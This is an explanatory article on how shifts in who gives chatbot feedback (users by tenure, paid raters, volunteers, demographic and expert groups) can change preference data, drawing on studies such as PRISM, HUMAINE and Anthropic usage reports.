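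The March edition also gives the best public evidence on how users differ by tenure. Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work, and their prompts took 12.3 years of education to read, compared with 11.5 for the others. AI research and revising manuscripts were among the tasks whose users had the longest average tenure, while writing haikus and checking sports scores were among those with the shortest.

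Claude also judged more of the longer-standing users' conversations successful, 73.1% against 66.7% for newer users. Some of the difference was due to the two groups bringing different tasks. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap was about 3 points, and it was about 4 points after further adjustments for things like country and choice of model. These are Claude's assessments, so they don't show whether experienced users would give more thumbs-up. Those users might get better answers but also be harder to please.

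Anthropic considers three explanations for the gap. People may get better at using Claude with practice. Early adopters may have been different from the start, for example because more of them were programmers. Or people who got poor results may have left. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 60 usually get what they want and 40 usually don't. If 20 of the 40 leave within six months, the share of remaining users who usually succeed rises from 60% to 75%, even if nobody has gotten better at using Claude.

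Each explanation implies a different kind of drift in preference data. If people learn, the same users may come to judge answers by different standards. If early adopters differ from later users, the data will shift as newcomers join, even if no one's tastes change. If disappointed users leave, the data can shift without any newcomers, because the people with the most complaints no longer give feedback. All three may be happening at once. Anthropic's adjustments make it unlikely that experienced users succeed only because they bring easier tasks, but a comparison of different people in a single week can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from each cause.

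The next edition, from June 2026, doesn't repeat the comparison by tenure, but Anthropic reports that its most recent users bring tasks that command lower wages. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. This gap of almost 15 points is about twice the 7-point rise between November and February, so the choice of days can strongly affect such figures. If every day had equal traffic, the weekly average would be about 39%. The newer figures also include Cowork, a tool that lets Claude carry out tasks with a user's files, so a lower average than February's doesn't show that personal use has fallen.

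Feedback can change on weekends. Some of the change may come from different people being active, and some from the same people doing different things, such as planning holidays instead of writing reports. A company that compared feedback from a Tuesday with feedback from a Saturday could mistake this weekly pattern for a lasting change in who gives feedback.

ChatGPT's users may also be a poor guide to who uses other AI models. Women made up only 12% of the roughly 9,700 people in a survey that Anthropic linked to Claude use, whereas users with typically feminine names send more than half of ChatGPT's messages. The survey was voluntary and left out infrequent users, so women's share of Claude's users could be considerably higher. Even so, the difference is large enough that we shouldn't assume Anthropic and OpenAI get feedback from similar people.

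### Paid raters

A paid team can be so small that a few departures change its makeup. OpenAI recruited the roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary demographic survey, three quarters were under 35, and about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Here, 22% is about four people. If ten of the 40 contractors had left and their replacements had done an equal share of the work, a quarter of the new judgments would have come from different people. The gender makeup of ChatGPT's user base took more than two years to shift by less than half as much.

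Instructions can limit the effect of such turnover. Paid raters apply their employer's rules as well as their own tastes, and those rules can change while the team stays the same. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to prioritize helpfulness when judging answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A friendly answer with a factual error might have won in training and lost in the final evaluation. Who the raters are matters more on questions the instructions leave open, such as how much warmth is too much.

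Some companies have replaced general raters with specialists. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did this abruptly in September 2025. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), citing Business Insider, reports that the company had cut at least 500 people from its data-labeling team. In an internal email quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, xAI told them it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors. xAI said publicly that it would immediately expand its specialist tutor team tenfold and was hiring in fields such as medicine and finance.

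It is unclear whether xAI carried out the planned tenfold increase. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reported the following June that the company had paused specialist hiring. The cuts show that a rater pool can change very quickly. But data labellers do many jobs besides comparing answers, such as writing examples for a model to imitate, so we can't tell from the cuts how much xAI's preference data changed.

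If other companies have made the same move, their users and paid raters may be growing less alike, as users become more like the general public and raters become more specialised. In the cover letter example, user feedback would increasingly favour the warm answer and paid raters the blunt one. The combined data could shift in either direction, or hardly at all, depending on how much of each kind of feedback the company used. This is an inference from one company's layoffs and two companies' usage figures, and nobody outside the companies can check it.

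Rater pools can also change without any decision by the people who use them. The PRISM feedback project recruited its participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. In July 2021 a teenager recommended Prolific in a TikTok video as a way to earn money. Tens of thousands of people, most of them young women, signed up within weeks, and researchers who had expected a balanced sample found that most of their participants were women.

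Suppose a researcher had been collecting comparisons of chatbot answers at the time, and the share of women among the raters had jumped from 50% to 85%. If women and men differed by 10 percentage points in how often they preferred an answer, its win rate would have moved by 3.5 points in a few weeks. With the same gap, two years of growth at ChatGPT would move the win rate by about one point. Prolific's researchers could find the cause because the site records participants' sex and age. A company that stored only the questions, answers and choices might have credited the change to its latest model update.

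## Which users leave feedback, and on which answers?

Frequent users probably leave more than their share of a chatbot's feedback, and so do people who got a noticeably bad answer. Both conclusions are tentative because companies publish very little about who gives feedback. The clearest measurement of how the ratings people choose to give differ from the opinions they don't volunteer comes from a music service in 2006.

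A user's feedback enters a chatbot's preference data only under three conditions. The company needs permission to use the person's data, the person has to be willing to respond, and something has to prompt a response, such as an obvious mistake or an invitation to choose between two answers. The last two conditions together determine the response rate.

Differences between groups multiply across the filters. Suppose students are twice as likely as accountants to let the company use their data, twice as likely to be people who respond, and twice as likely to have an occasion to respond. Each message from a student is then eight times as likely to produce a usable judgment as one from an accountant. If the two groups sent equal numbers of messages, accountants would supply a ninth of the feedback.

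### Whose data a company may use

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 28 policy documents, concludes that all six chatbot developers it covers train on users' chats. For Amazon, the reviewers relied on a notice in the chat interface, because the company's written policies don't mention training on chats. Companies commonly train on consumers' chats unless the consumer opts out.

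A change in the consent rule can change who is in the data, even if the same people keep using the model. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats unless they switched the setting off. Previously, it had done so only if they switched it on (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Existing users had to choose by October 8 to keep using Claude, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The training data could now include everyone who didn't object, instead of only those who volunteered.

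This matters less for thumbs feedback, because at OpenAI and some other companies, pressing the button overrides an opt-out. Anthropic reserves the same right to train on rated conversations in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), a user who sends feedback with the "Keep activity" setting off also shares their last 24 hours of chats, which Google may use to improve its AI. Microsoft, by contrast, says it doesn't train Copilot on data from people who have opted out.

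At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, someone who opted out can still get through the first two filters by rating a single answer. The company may then learn from the one conversation that annoyed them but not from their hundred good ones. Some people may also hold back because they know that a rating shares the conversation. A lawyer, for example, might leave a bad answer unrated to protect a client's details.

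Some users' feedback is excluded from training altogether. Microsoft doesn't train Copilot on data from signed-in users under 18, people who aren't signed in, or anyone in Brazil, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea, Vietnam or mainland China. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives thumbs ratings as an example of data the company's models can learn from. Microsoft may eventually extend training to some of the excluded countries. If it began to train on Brazilian users' data, their preferences could enter the training signal all at once, even though Brazilians had been using Copilot for years.

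Employers can also decide whether their staff can give feedback. An administrator of an Anthropic business account can switch off the thumbs buttons for the whole organisation. OpenAI says its Playground, a page where developers test models, shows a thumbs-down button if the organisation allows feedback sharing. It doesn't mention a thumbs-up button, so the Playground may collect complaints but no praise.

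### Who is willing to respond

For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, six months after the product launched. They recruited people through social media, AI forums and Prolific. On Prolific, they first asked people about their chatbot use and feedback, then invited suitable respondents to the main survey. Because of this selection, the 76% of respondents who had used the thumbs buttons is a poor guide to the share among all users.

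People who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to have pressed a thumbs button, but the link was weak, at 0.17 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). Cooper and Zafiroglu found no significant link between using the thumbs and age, gender, region or work in AI. But they sought out people who had given feedback, which excluded many silent users who might have revealed a difference.

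Even the link with frequency is hard to interpret, because the question was whether people had ever used the buttons. If everyone rated 1% of the answers they received, someone who had received 20 answers would have an 18% chance of having rated at least one, and someone who had received 200 would have an 87% chance. Frequent users would look more willing to give feedback even though they rated the same share of answers. The survey therefore supports the idea that frequent users are over-represented among people who give feedback, but not that they rate a larger share of the answers they receive.

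Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback, 27 said they didn't know about the option, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one was dissatisfied but thought feedback would change nothing. This is a small group of early users, but it suggests that people who leave no feedback often either don't know about the option or are mildly content.

Newcomers to AI may be less likely to know that they can give feedback. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, had little experience using AI for complex tasks, and four of them hadn't known that they could give feedback. The study counted telling the chatbot what was wrong as feedback,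 as well as pressing buttons.

If other newcomers are similar, they will start using the model well before they start leaving feedback. The preference data would then lag behind changes in who uses the model, as it did in the cover letter example when everyday users seldom responded. A redesigned interface could end the lag abruptly. Sharma and colleagues built a chat interface that helps users comment on answers and tested it with 20 people. They gave more frequent and more useful feedback than they did in ChatGPT.

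Even a service for the general public attracts a particular kind of volunteer. The French government runs compar:IA, a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that the site collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. Voters need no account and receive no payment, but they tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and the team's outreach through schools and institutions adds to this skew. They probably also ask fewer questions about their work than people do elsewhere, because the site may publish what they type.

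compar:IA doesn't record voters' ages or occupations, so the team can't weight the votes to match the French population. This could soon matter more. The site had about 300,000 visitors in its first 16 months, but the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital-skills platform. If many of them vote, the site's ranking of models could change for that reason alone, and the records wouldn't show which votes were theirs.

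### When a few people supply much of the feedback

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot every day and 700 use it once a week, and everyone sends one message per visit. Each group sends 700 messages a week. The daily users prefer the blunt answer about the cover letter 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the weekly users.

The message-weighted average, which counts every message equally, is 55% in favour of bluntness. The person-weighted average, which counts every person equally, is 44%. If everyone has the same response rate, the feedback will match the message-weighted average, so the company would train its AI to be blunt although the average user leans toward warmth. Both figures are valid, and the company has to decide whether its target population is messages or people.

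Short tests create the same imbalance even when they count each person once. Companies often try out a change with an A/B test, showing it to a random portion of their users for a few days. Wang, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft explain in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) that such tests over-represent heavy users, because people enter a test only if they use the product while it is running. In the example, a one-day test would reach all 100 daily users but only about 100 of the weekly ones. It would show 55% in favour of bluntness, compared with 44% in a test lasting a full week.

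The same thing could happen to feedback after a new model's release. Regulars try it on the first day, and occasional users arrive over the following weeks. If approval of blunt answers fell over that time, the company might think the novelty had worn off, even if the real cause was the change in users. Wang and colleagues developed a statistical correction that reduces the bias in A/B tests by estimating how the result depends on the number of users observed.

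*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) reports how votes were distributed among volunteers on a website where people compare AI-generated three-dimensional objects. The median voter cast 8 votes, but the mean was 15.2 because some people cast far more. Only 3.7% of voters cast more than 50 votes, so Ebert considers participation broad, but those roughly 300 people must have cast at least 12% of the 123,243 votes, more than three times their share of the voters. Thumbs feedback on a chatbot could be more or less concentrated.

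A company can limit the influence of heavy users only if it can tell which judgments came from the same person. Privacy measures can make that harder. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID before using it, and doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. Unless it keeps some other label or adjusts how much each rating counts before removing the link, it can't tell whether 50 thumbs-up ratings came from 50 people or from one.

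### Which answers prompt a response

Whether people leave feedback often depends on the answer. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that people respond mostly when an answer delights or fails them, which fits the 17 satisfied users who told Cooper and Zafiroglu that they saw no need to comment. If this affected every kind of answer equally, a company would misjudge overall satisfaction but could still tell which kind of answer people liked better. The training signal becomes misleading when some kinds of answer draw more responses than others.

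In the earlier example, 80% of answers satisfied users but the recorded approval rate was only 29%. Suppose those figures hold for warm answers, and that blunt answers satisfy just as many users but get a thumbs-down 20% of the time when they disappoint, instead of 10%, because a harsh answer upsets people more. The recorded approval rate for blunt answers is then 17%. A reward model trained on these reactions would score warm answers higher, although users were equally satisfied with both.

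Some failures get no feedback because users don't notice them. Experienced users told Sharma and colleagues that they often gave an answer only a quick "gut check", and that under time pressure they might copy it without thinking about feedback. A false but fluent answer may therefore be less likely to get a thumbs-down than an overlong or rude one. Experts catch more false answers in their own fields, so if programmers left a consumer chatbot, complaints about faulty code could fall even if the code didn't improve.

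Other users notice the problem but don't report it. The ones Sharma and colleagues interviewed often rephrased the question, started a new chat, switched to a different chatbot or fixed the answer themselves. Very bad answers can be missing from the feedback too, so it is risky to assume that complaints are always over-represented.

OpenAI sometimes asks ChatGPT users for feedback. In 2023, when users requested a second version of an answer, ChatGPT asked whether it was better, worse or the same. People presumably request a second version mostly when the first disappoints them, so these comparisons would over-represent questions that the model handled badly. By May 2024, ChatGPT also sometimes showed two answers and asked the user to pick one. If OpenAI chooses when to do this at random, the request doesn't depend on how good an answer was, although users can still ignore it.

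### What happened with randomly chosen songs

The best way to learn what self-chosen ratings leave out is to ask people to rate things they didn't choose. Yahoo's music service, which let listeners rate songs from 1 to 5 whenever they wanted, did this in 2006. In a separate survey, 5,400 listeners each rated ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000. Marlin and Zemel (2009) compared the two kinds of rating in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*.

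In the data that Yahoo released to researchers, ratings average about 2.9 for songs that people chose to rate and about 1.8 for random songs. The first figure includes some listeners who didn't take the survey, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. Almost two thirds of the people surveyed said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Marlin and Zemel also predicted the ratings of random songs more accurately with methods that accounted for this selection than with methods that ignored it.

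As with music, the ratings chatbot users choose to give can be a poor guide to how they would rate everything else. But music listeners gave too many high ratings, while chatbot users may give too many low ones. One reason is that listeners largely choose what they hear, so a jazz fan may never play the heavy metal songs they would rate 1. Chatbot users see an answer only after asking for it, so they can't seek out the ones they will like. They can learn to avoid the kinds of question a chatbot answers badly, but this is a weaker form of choice.

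The size of the gap doesn't carry over to chatbots either. It reflects both which songs people came across and which of those they chose to rate, and only the second has a close equivalent in a chatbot. Listeners also had more to gain from rating a song, because Yahoo used the ratings to choose what to play next. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer usually brings the user no obvious benefit.

Yahoo's survey removed only one of the three filters. It assigned the songs, so people's taste no longer determined which ones they rated, but listeners still had to agree to take part. A chatbot company could similarly ask users to rate randomly selected answers. This would show which answers its ordinary feedback misses, but not what people who ignore every request think.

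### Feedback in the conversation itself

Some people who never press a feedback button still tell the chatbot that it has made a mistake. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such remarks in a million conversations from a website where people try out different models. They read 223 conversations in which the user sent more than one message, and found 101 remarks containing feedback, spread across 77 conversations. Of these remarks, 37 repeated or rephrased the request, 31 pointed out an error, 24 asked for clarification and only 9 were positive.

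Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used an AI model to search the full collection. The search found about 174,000 remarks in 115,000 conversations, with roughly 15 negative remarks for each positive one. They suggest that negative remarks are more common because users may get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but gain nothing by thanking it.

These figures are rough. When the researchers checked the AI model's findings against their own reading, only 43% of its identifications were correct, and it had missed 42% of the remarks they found. Some of the errors were debatable, since a follow-up question can be a complaint that something was missing or just the next thing the user wants to know. The measured rate also depends on how feedback is defined. The AI model found feedback in about 12% of the million conversations, but Sharma and colleagues cite another dataset, WildFeedback, in which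 fewer than 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained any.

The remarks can still be useful for training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on answers that had received positive remarks, and a human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the original models had never learned to act as chat assistants, so this was an easy test. The test also can't show whether the remarks represent what most users want.

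This method probably reaches some people whom the buttons miss. Someone who doesn't know what the thumbs icon is for can still type "that's not what I asked". But the method only works if the user sends a second message. About two thirds of the million conversations ended after one question and one answer, so they couldn't contain any feedback of this kind. Presumably some of those users had got what they wanted and others had given up. The method also misses people who start a new chat when an answer disappoints them, unless the company can connect the two chats.

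Conversational feedback therefore favours people who continue the conversation. It also gives heavy users more influence, because they send more messages that could contain feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted conversations rather than people, so we can't tell how much of the feedback came from users who never press a feedback button.

The method also depends more on users' permission to train on their chats. Pressing a thumbs button can override a user's opt-out, but a complaint typed to the chatbot presumably doesn't count as feedback to the company, so the opt-out would still apply. If privacy-conscious professionals opt out more often than other users, a company that replaced its buttons with this method would get more of its feedback from newcomers and less from those professionals.

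## Do different groups prefer different answers?

Groups differ in which AI answers they prefer, but usually much less than individuals within a group do. In a study of more than 23,000 people, preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. Smaller studies suggest that preferences also differ by expertise, sometimes enough that experts and non-experts favor different answers. Hardly any evidence exists on whether newcomers and experienced users prefer different answers, even though a growing product gains newcomers all the time.

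### Age, ethnicity and politics

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduced HUMAINE, a public ranking of chatbots that shows how results vary between groups. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models. Each participant picked a topic and chatted with two unnamed models side by side, sending every message to both. After at least three turns, the participant chose a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities such as communication style.

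All three authors work for Prolific, which also supplied PRISM's participants. Prolific sells access to participants, so it benefits if AI companies decide they need raters from many different groups. The authors have released their data, so others can check the results.

They recruited separately for 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. These groups overlap. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them, and if Democrats in the sample are younger than Republicans, a simple comparison of the two parties is partly a comparison of young and old. Petrova and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the three influences. It gives each chatbot a general skill score, then adjusts the score for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics:

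advantage of A over B = (A's skill − B's skill) + (sum of A's three adjustments − sum of B's three adjustments) ÷ √3

The larger the advantage, the more likely A is to win. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments combined on the same scale as a single one. The model is hierarchical, so it estimates from the data how large the adjustments for age, ethnicity or politics tend to be, and pulls adjustments with little support in the data toward zero. For the overall ranking, the researchers weighted the groups to match census figures.

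A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The average difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older participants, ranking first with them in both countries. But according to Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an introduction to the ranking, some models performed very consistently across all groups.

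Some of the age difference may come from what people asked. Participants chose their own topics, and older people may have asked questions that suited different models. If so, people of different ages might still agree about the same answer to the same question.

Older participants also declared more ties. On reasoning and task performance, people aged 55 and over called 39% of comparisons a tie, compared with 32% for those aged 18 to 34. A company that discarded ties from such data would keep 61% of the older group's judgments and 68% of the younger group's, reducing the older group's influence by about a tenth relative to the younger group's.

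### Differences between countries and within them

PRISM covers more of the world but is much smaller and older. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Participants put a question to up to four of 21 models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Model rankings varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall, one of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa.

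These models are now obsolete, and some of the shifts may be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, which were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly. Dividing 1,500 people among the world's regions leaves groups not much larger than that.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran a larger test at Meta. The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,000 people, chosen to be nationally representative, in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer. Most of the opposing pairs contrasted traditional with secular values, or security with self-expression. These are the two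 main dimensions on which countries differ in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of attitudes.

People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred, but the overall pattern was similar in all five countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests were everyday and non-political. Countries do differ on subjects such as God and abortion, which the World Values Survey asks about.

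If this holds more generally, gaining many users in Brazil or India may do little to change which values a chatbot's users prefer in answers to everyday requests. The new users could still differ in other ways, such as how long or formal they like answers to be.

A disagreement between groups can also stay hidden because the AI rarely writes the answers they disagree about. For example, a religious user who is struggling with a loss might prefer an answer that mentions faith, but can't choose one if both answers on the screen are secular. Even if the chatbot gained a million religious users, its comparison data might not show this preference.

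Zhang and colleagues had 21 models each write sets of four answers to the same request. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned toward traditional values. When they asked a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. If a company made this change, people could choose answers they hadn't been offered before, so a disagreement that had existed for years could suddenly appear in the data and look like a change in the company's users.

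The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same set of answers for 2,582 of the prompts, which makes it possible to compare their judgments directly. This is difficult in PRISM and HUMAINE because participants wrote their own questions.

### Which questions divide people most

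People seem to agree more about whether an answer should be accurate than about what values it should express. Before PRISM's participants tried any models, they rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little variation. Matching the user's values averaged 54, and individual ratings varied widely.

Some value questions divide groups much more than others. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that in the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but only about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. A change in users' politics would therefore probably affect feedback on answers about parenting roles more than on answers about savings accounts.

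Judgments of safety and offensiveness also depend on the item. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed eight datasets of such judgments. They sorted the raters' countries into four groups, using the same two value dimensions as the Meta survey, and looked for items that a majority in exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. In most of the datasets they could test, about 10% of items met this definition, although a stricter threshold reduced the overall rate to about 3%. One such item was a hostile comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from one group of countries judged it harmful, and none of the eight from another did.

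Such disagreements may rarely come up in ordinary use. When HUMAINE's participants judged which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they picked an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues think that open-ended conversations don't reliably reveal these qualities. A change in who gives feedback could therefore have little effect on most of a chatbot's feedback but a large effect on feedback about a few sensitive subjects.

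### Most of the variation is between individuals

Some studies find very little difference between demographic groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) recruited 550 raters to judge 2,262 dilemmas a person might bring to a chatbot. In one, a manager frightened of layoffs asks whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. For each dilemma, ten raters chose which course of action they thought was better.

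Men and women both favoured the more assertive option 49% of the time. Americans, English people and everyone else all favoured the more empathetic option 42% of the time. Leaving aside groups with only a few dozen ratings, the largest gap was between two age groups. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose the more empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

This is good evidence that these groups don't differ much in their general tendencies, at least in the United States and the United Kingdom, where most of the raters lived. But each figure is an average over hundreds of dilemmas. If younger people preferred to stand up to a boss and older people preferred to stand up to a relative, both groups could favour the assertive option 49% of the time while disagreeing about almost every case. The raters also judged what someone should do, not how blunt or warm a chatbot's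 advice should be.

Some raters are stricter than others, and Saakyan and colleagues measured how much demographics explain such differences between individuals. Age, gender and ethnicity (where recorded) explained an average of 5.25% of the variation across the eight datasets, and raters' cultural region explained 5.08%. In PRISM, the figures were only 2.73% and 1.42%. These numbers, too, describe general tendencies, so they could miss disagreements between groups about particular items.

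Group membership can matter for training even when it explains little about individual choices. In the cover letter example, specialists choose the blunt answer 70% of the time and everyday users 40%. If the two groups are the same size, group membership explains only about 9% of the variation in individual choices, because many specialists choose the warm answer and many everyday users choose the blunt one. If the rates were 55% and 45%, it would explain just 1%. Group membership would then predict individual choices poorly, but the two groups would still have different majorities, so a change in their shares could reverse the overall result.

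Rankings can make small differences look large. Suppose five chatbots win 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54% of their comparisons. If the last-placed chatbot's win rate is 5 points higher in one group, and the others' rates are unchanged, it ranks first in that group. Many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models were too close for the researchers to separate statistically, so a shift of several places may reflect only a small difference in preference. The average shift of 2.8 places is therefore hard to translate into an effect on training. To calculate a composition effect, we would need to know how many percentage points apart the age groups are when they judge the same pair of answers.

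The number of raters also affects whether individual or group differences matter more. Suppose people's chances of preferring the blunt answer vary around the average with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If a company replaced a team of 40 raters with 40 others from the same population, the average would typically move by about 4 points, even if the new team matched the old one in age, gender and nationality. Replacing a million raters this way would move the average by only a few hundredths of a point. Turnover in a small paid team can therefore shift preference data without any demographic change. Among millions of users, individual differences mostly cancel out, so lasting differences between groups matter more.

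Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They used the ratings of 100 randomly chosen people to pick a favourite model, then checked how well it suited others. In the US sample, a model picked by 100 men tended to suit the population less well than one picked by 100 people of any gender. A model picked by 100 white people tended to suit the whole population slightly better than one picked by a representative group, but it suited non-white people less well. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when they saw it with up to three others, so no single model would have satisfied everyone.

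### Experts and everyday users

Studies of writing and medicine have found larger differences between experts and other people, although many of them compare AI answers with human ones rather than with each other. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages by AI models and expert human writers. When the AI models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers chose the AI passages for quality in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

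The trained readers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained readers scored 0.41 for writing quality and the general readers scored 0.08. If chatbot users are similar, a shift from expert to general raters could change which answer wins and narrow the winning margin, because the new raters' votes would be more evenly split.

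Even among professionals, preferences can reverse with experience. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers from AMIE, a medical AI system developed by Google, with answers by the doctors who had written up the cases. They didn't know which was which. Residents, who are still in training, preferred AMIE's answer 67% of the time, compared with 55% for fellows, who are further along, and 36% for consultants, the most senior group. Consultants are usually older than residents, so age may explain part of the difference.

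In other studies, non-experts seem to have missed differences that experts noticed. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated some chatbots' answers to medical questions clearly higher than others', while ten laypeople rated all the chatbots favourably. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) found no significant difference between participants' ratings of answers that experts considered perfect and of the rest. The medical study is very small, but if the pattern holds, collecting more of the feedback from everyday users would weaken the reward for accuracy, even if those users want accurate answers as much as experts do.

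Experts and other people sometimes prefer the same answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users rated AI answers higher than answers written by therapists. How much the two groups' preferences differ probably depends on the subject and on whether a good answer requires knowledge that only experts have.

There is less evidence about how experts and others choose between two AI answers. In *ExPerT* (2026), 16 people rated several AI answers to their own questions about chemistry, computer science or business. Answers tailored to their stated level of expertise averaged 4.01 out of 5, and untailored answers averaged 3.59. This suggests that people with different levels of knowledge want different answers to the same question. But the researchers didn't ask beginners and experts to rate the same answers, which would have tested this directly.

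Scale AI, a company that sells data for training AI, published the largest study of preferences by profession. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (2026) covers more than 100,000 comparisons from Showdown, the company's chatbot ranking, and reports that software engineers and non-experts preferred different families of models for coding. Preference data from a consumer chatbot would shift in a similar way if programmers left and the general public replaced them.

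However, engineers asked more about infrastructure and security, while non-experts asked more about AI models and data tools, so the result doesn't show that the two groups would disagree about the same answer. The voters may also not be typical of their professions. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), they are Scale contributors who volunteer without pay and get free access to the models.

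### Newcomers and experienced users

Evidence about experience with chatbots is even scarcer. HUMAINE's statistical model doesn't include such experience. PRISM's participants reported how familiar they were with language models: 10% were not familiar at all, 61% somewhat familiar and 28% very familiar. But none of PRISM's three main analyses compares these groups' preferences. Anthropic's comparison of newer and longer-term Claude users didn't measure which kinds of answer they preferred.

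One direct test would be to show the same pairs of answers to people in their first week with a chatbot and to people who have used it for a year. An AI company could easily do this because it knows when each account was created, but no company appears to have published the results of such a test.

Some of the difference between age groups in HUMAINE may come from unfamiliarity with chatbots, if the older participants had used them less. If many older people joined a company's chatbot, that part of the difference would shrink as they got used to it, while any part due to age itself would remain.

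## Did the raters change, or did their standards?

Average ratings can change because different people are giving them or because the same people have changed their standards, and the average alone can't show which happened. Reviews of a new book often get worse as more of them come from readers who weren't already fans of the author. But on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers, the same voters also became harsher toward models that hadn't changed, so a change in who voted may explain some of the trend there but not all of it. A company could learn much more about its own feedback by asking people to judge the same saved answers repeatedly.

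### When the fans arrive first

The classic evidence that ratings can shift because the raters change comes from book reviews. *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews* (Li and Hitt, 2007) studied 2,203 hardback books on Amazon. A typical book's average rating started at about 4.3 stars and settled near 3.9, with the remaining gap halving every four and a half weeks. Ratings fell for 71% of the books and rose for 18%.

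Li and Hitt argue that ratings fall because an author's fans buy a new book first and like it more than later readers do. Suppose fans give it 4.5 stars and other readers 3.7. If fans write 80% of the reviews at first and 25% later, the average falls from 4.34 to 3.90 without any reader changing their mind. Ratings were more likely to fall when the author had published many earlier books, and so presumably had more fans, which supports this explanation.

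However, Li and Hitt inferred that the reviewers had changed from each book's average rating and didn't follow individual reviewers. In *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion*, Godes and Silva (2012) found that, after accounting for the calendar date, a book's ratings tended to rise with time since its release. One possible reason is that reviewers were becoming stricter about all books over those years. They also found that each new review tended to be lower than the one before, even after accounting for differences between reviewers. So a change of reviewers may not fully explain the pattern in book ratings either.

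*The weekend effect in online reviews* (2025) analysed 400 million reviews on 33 platforms and found that those written at weekends are slightly less favourable. A main reason is that different people write them.

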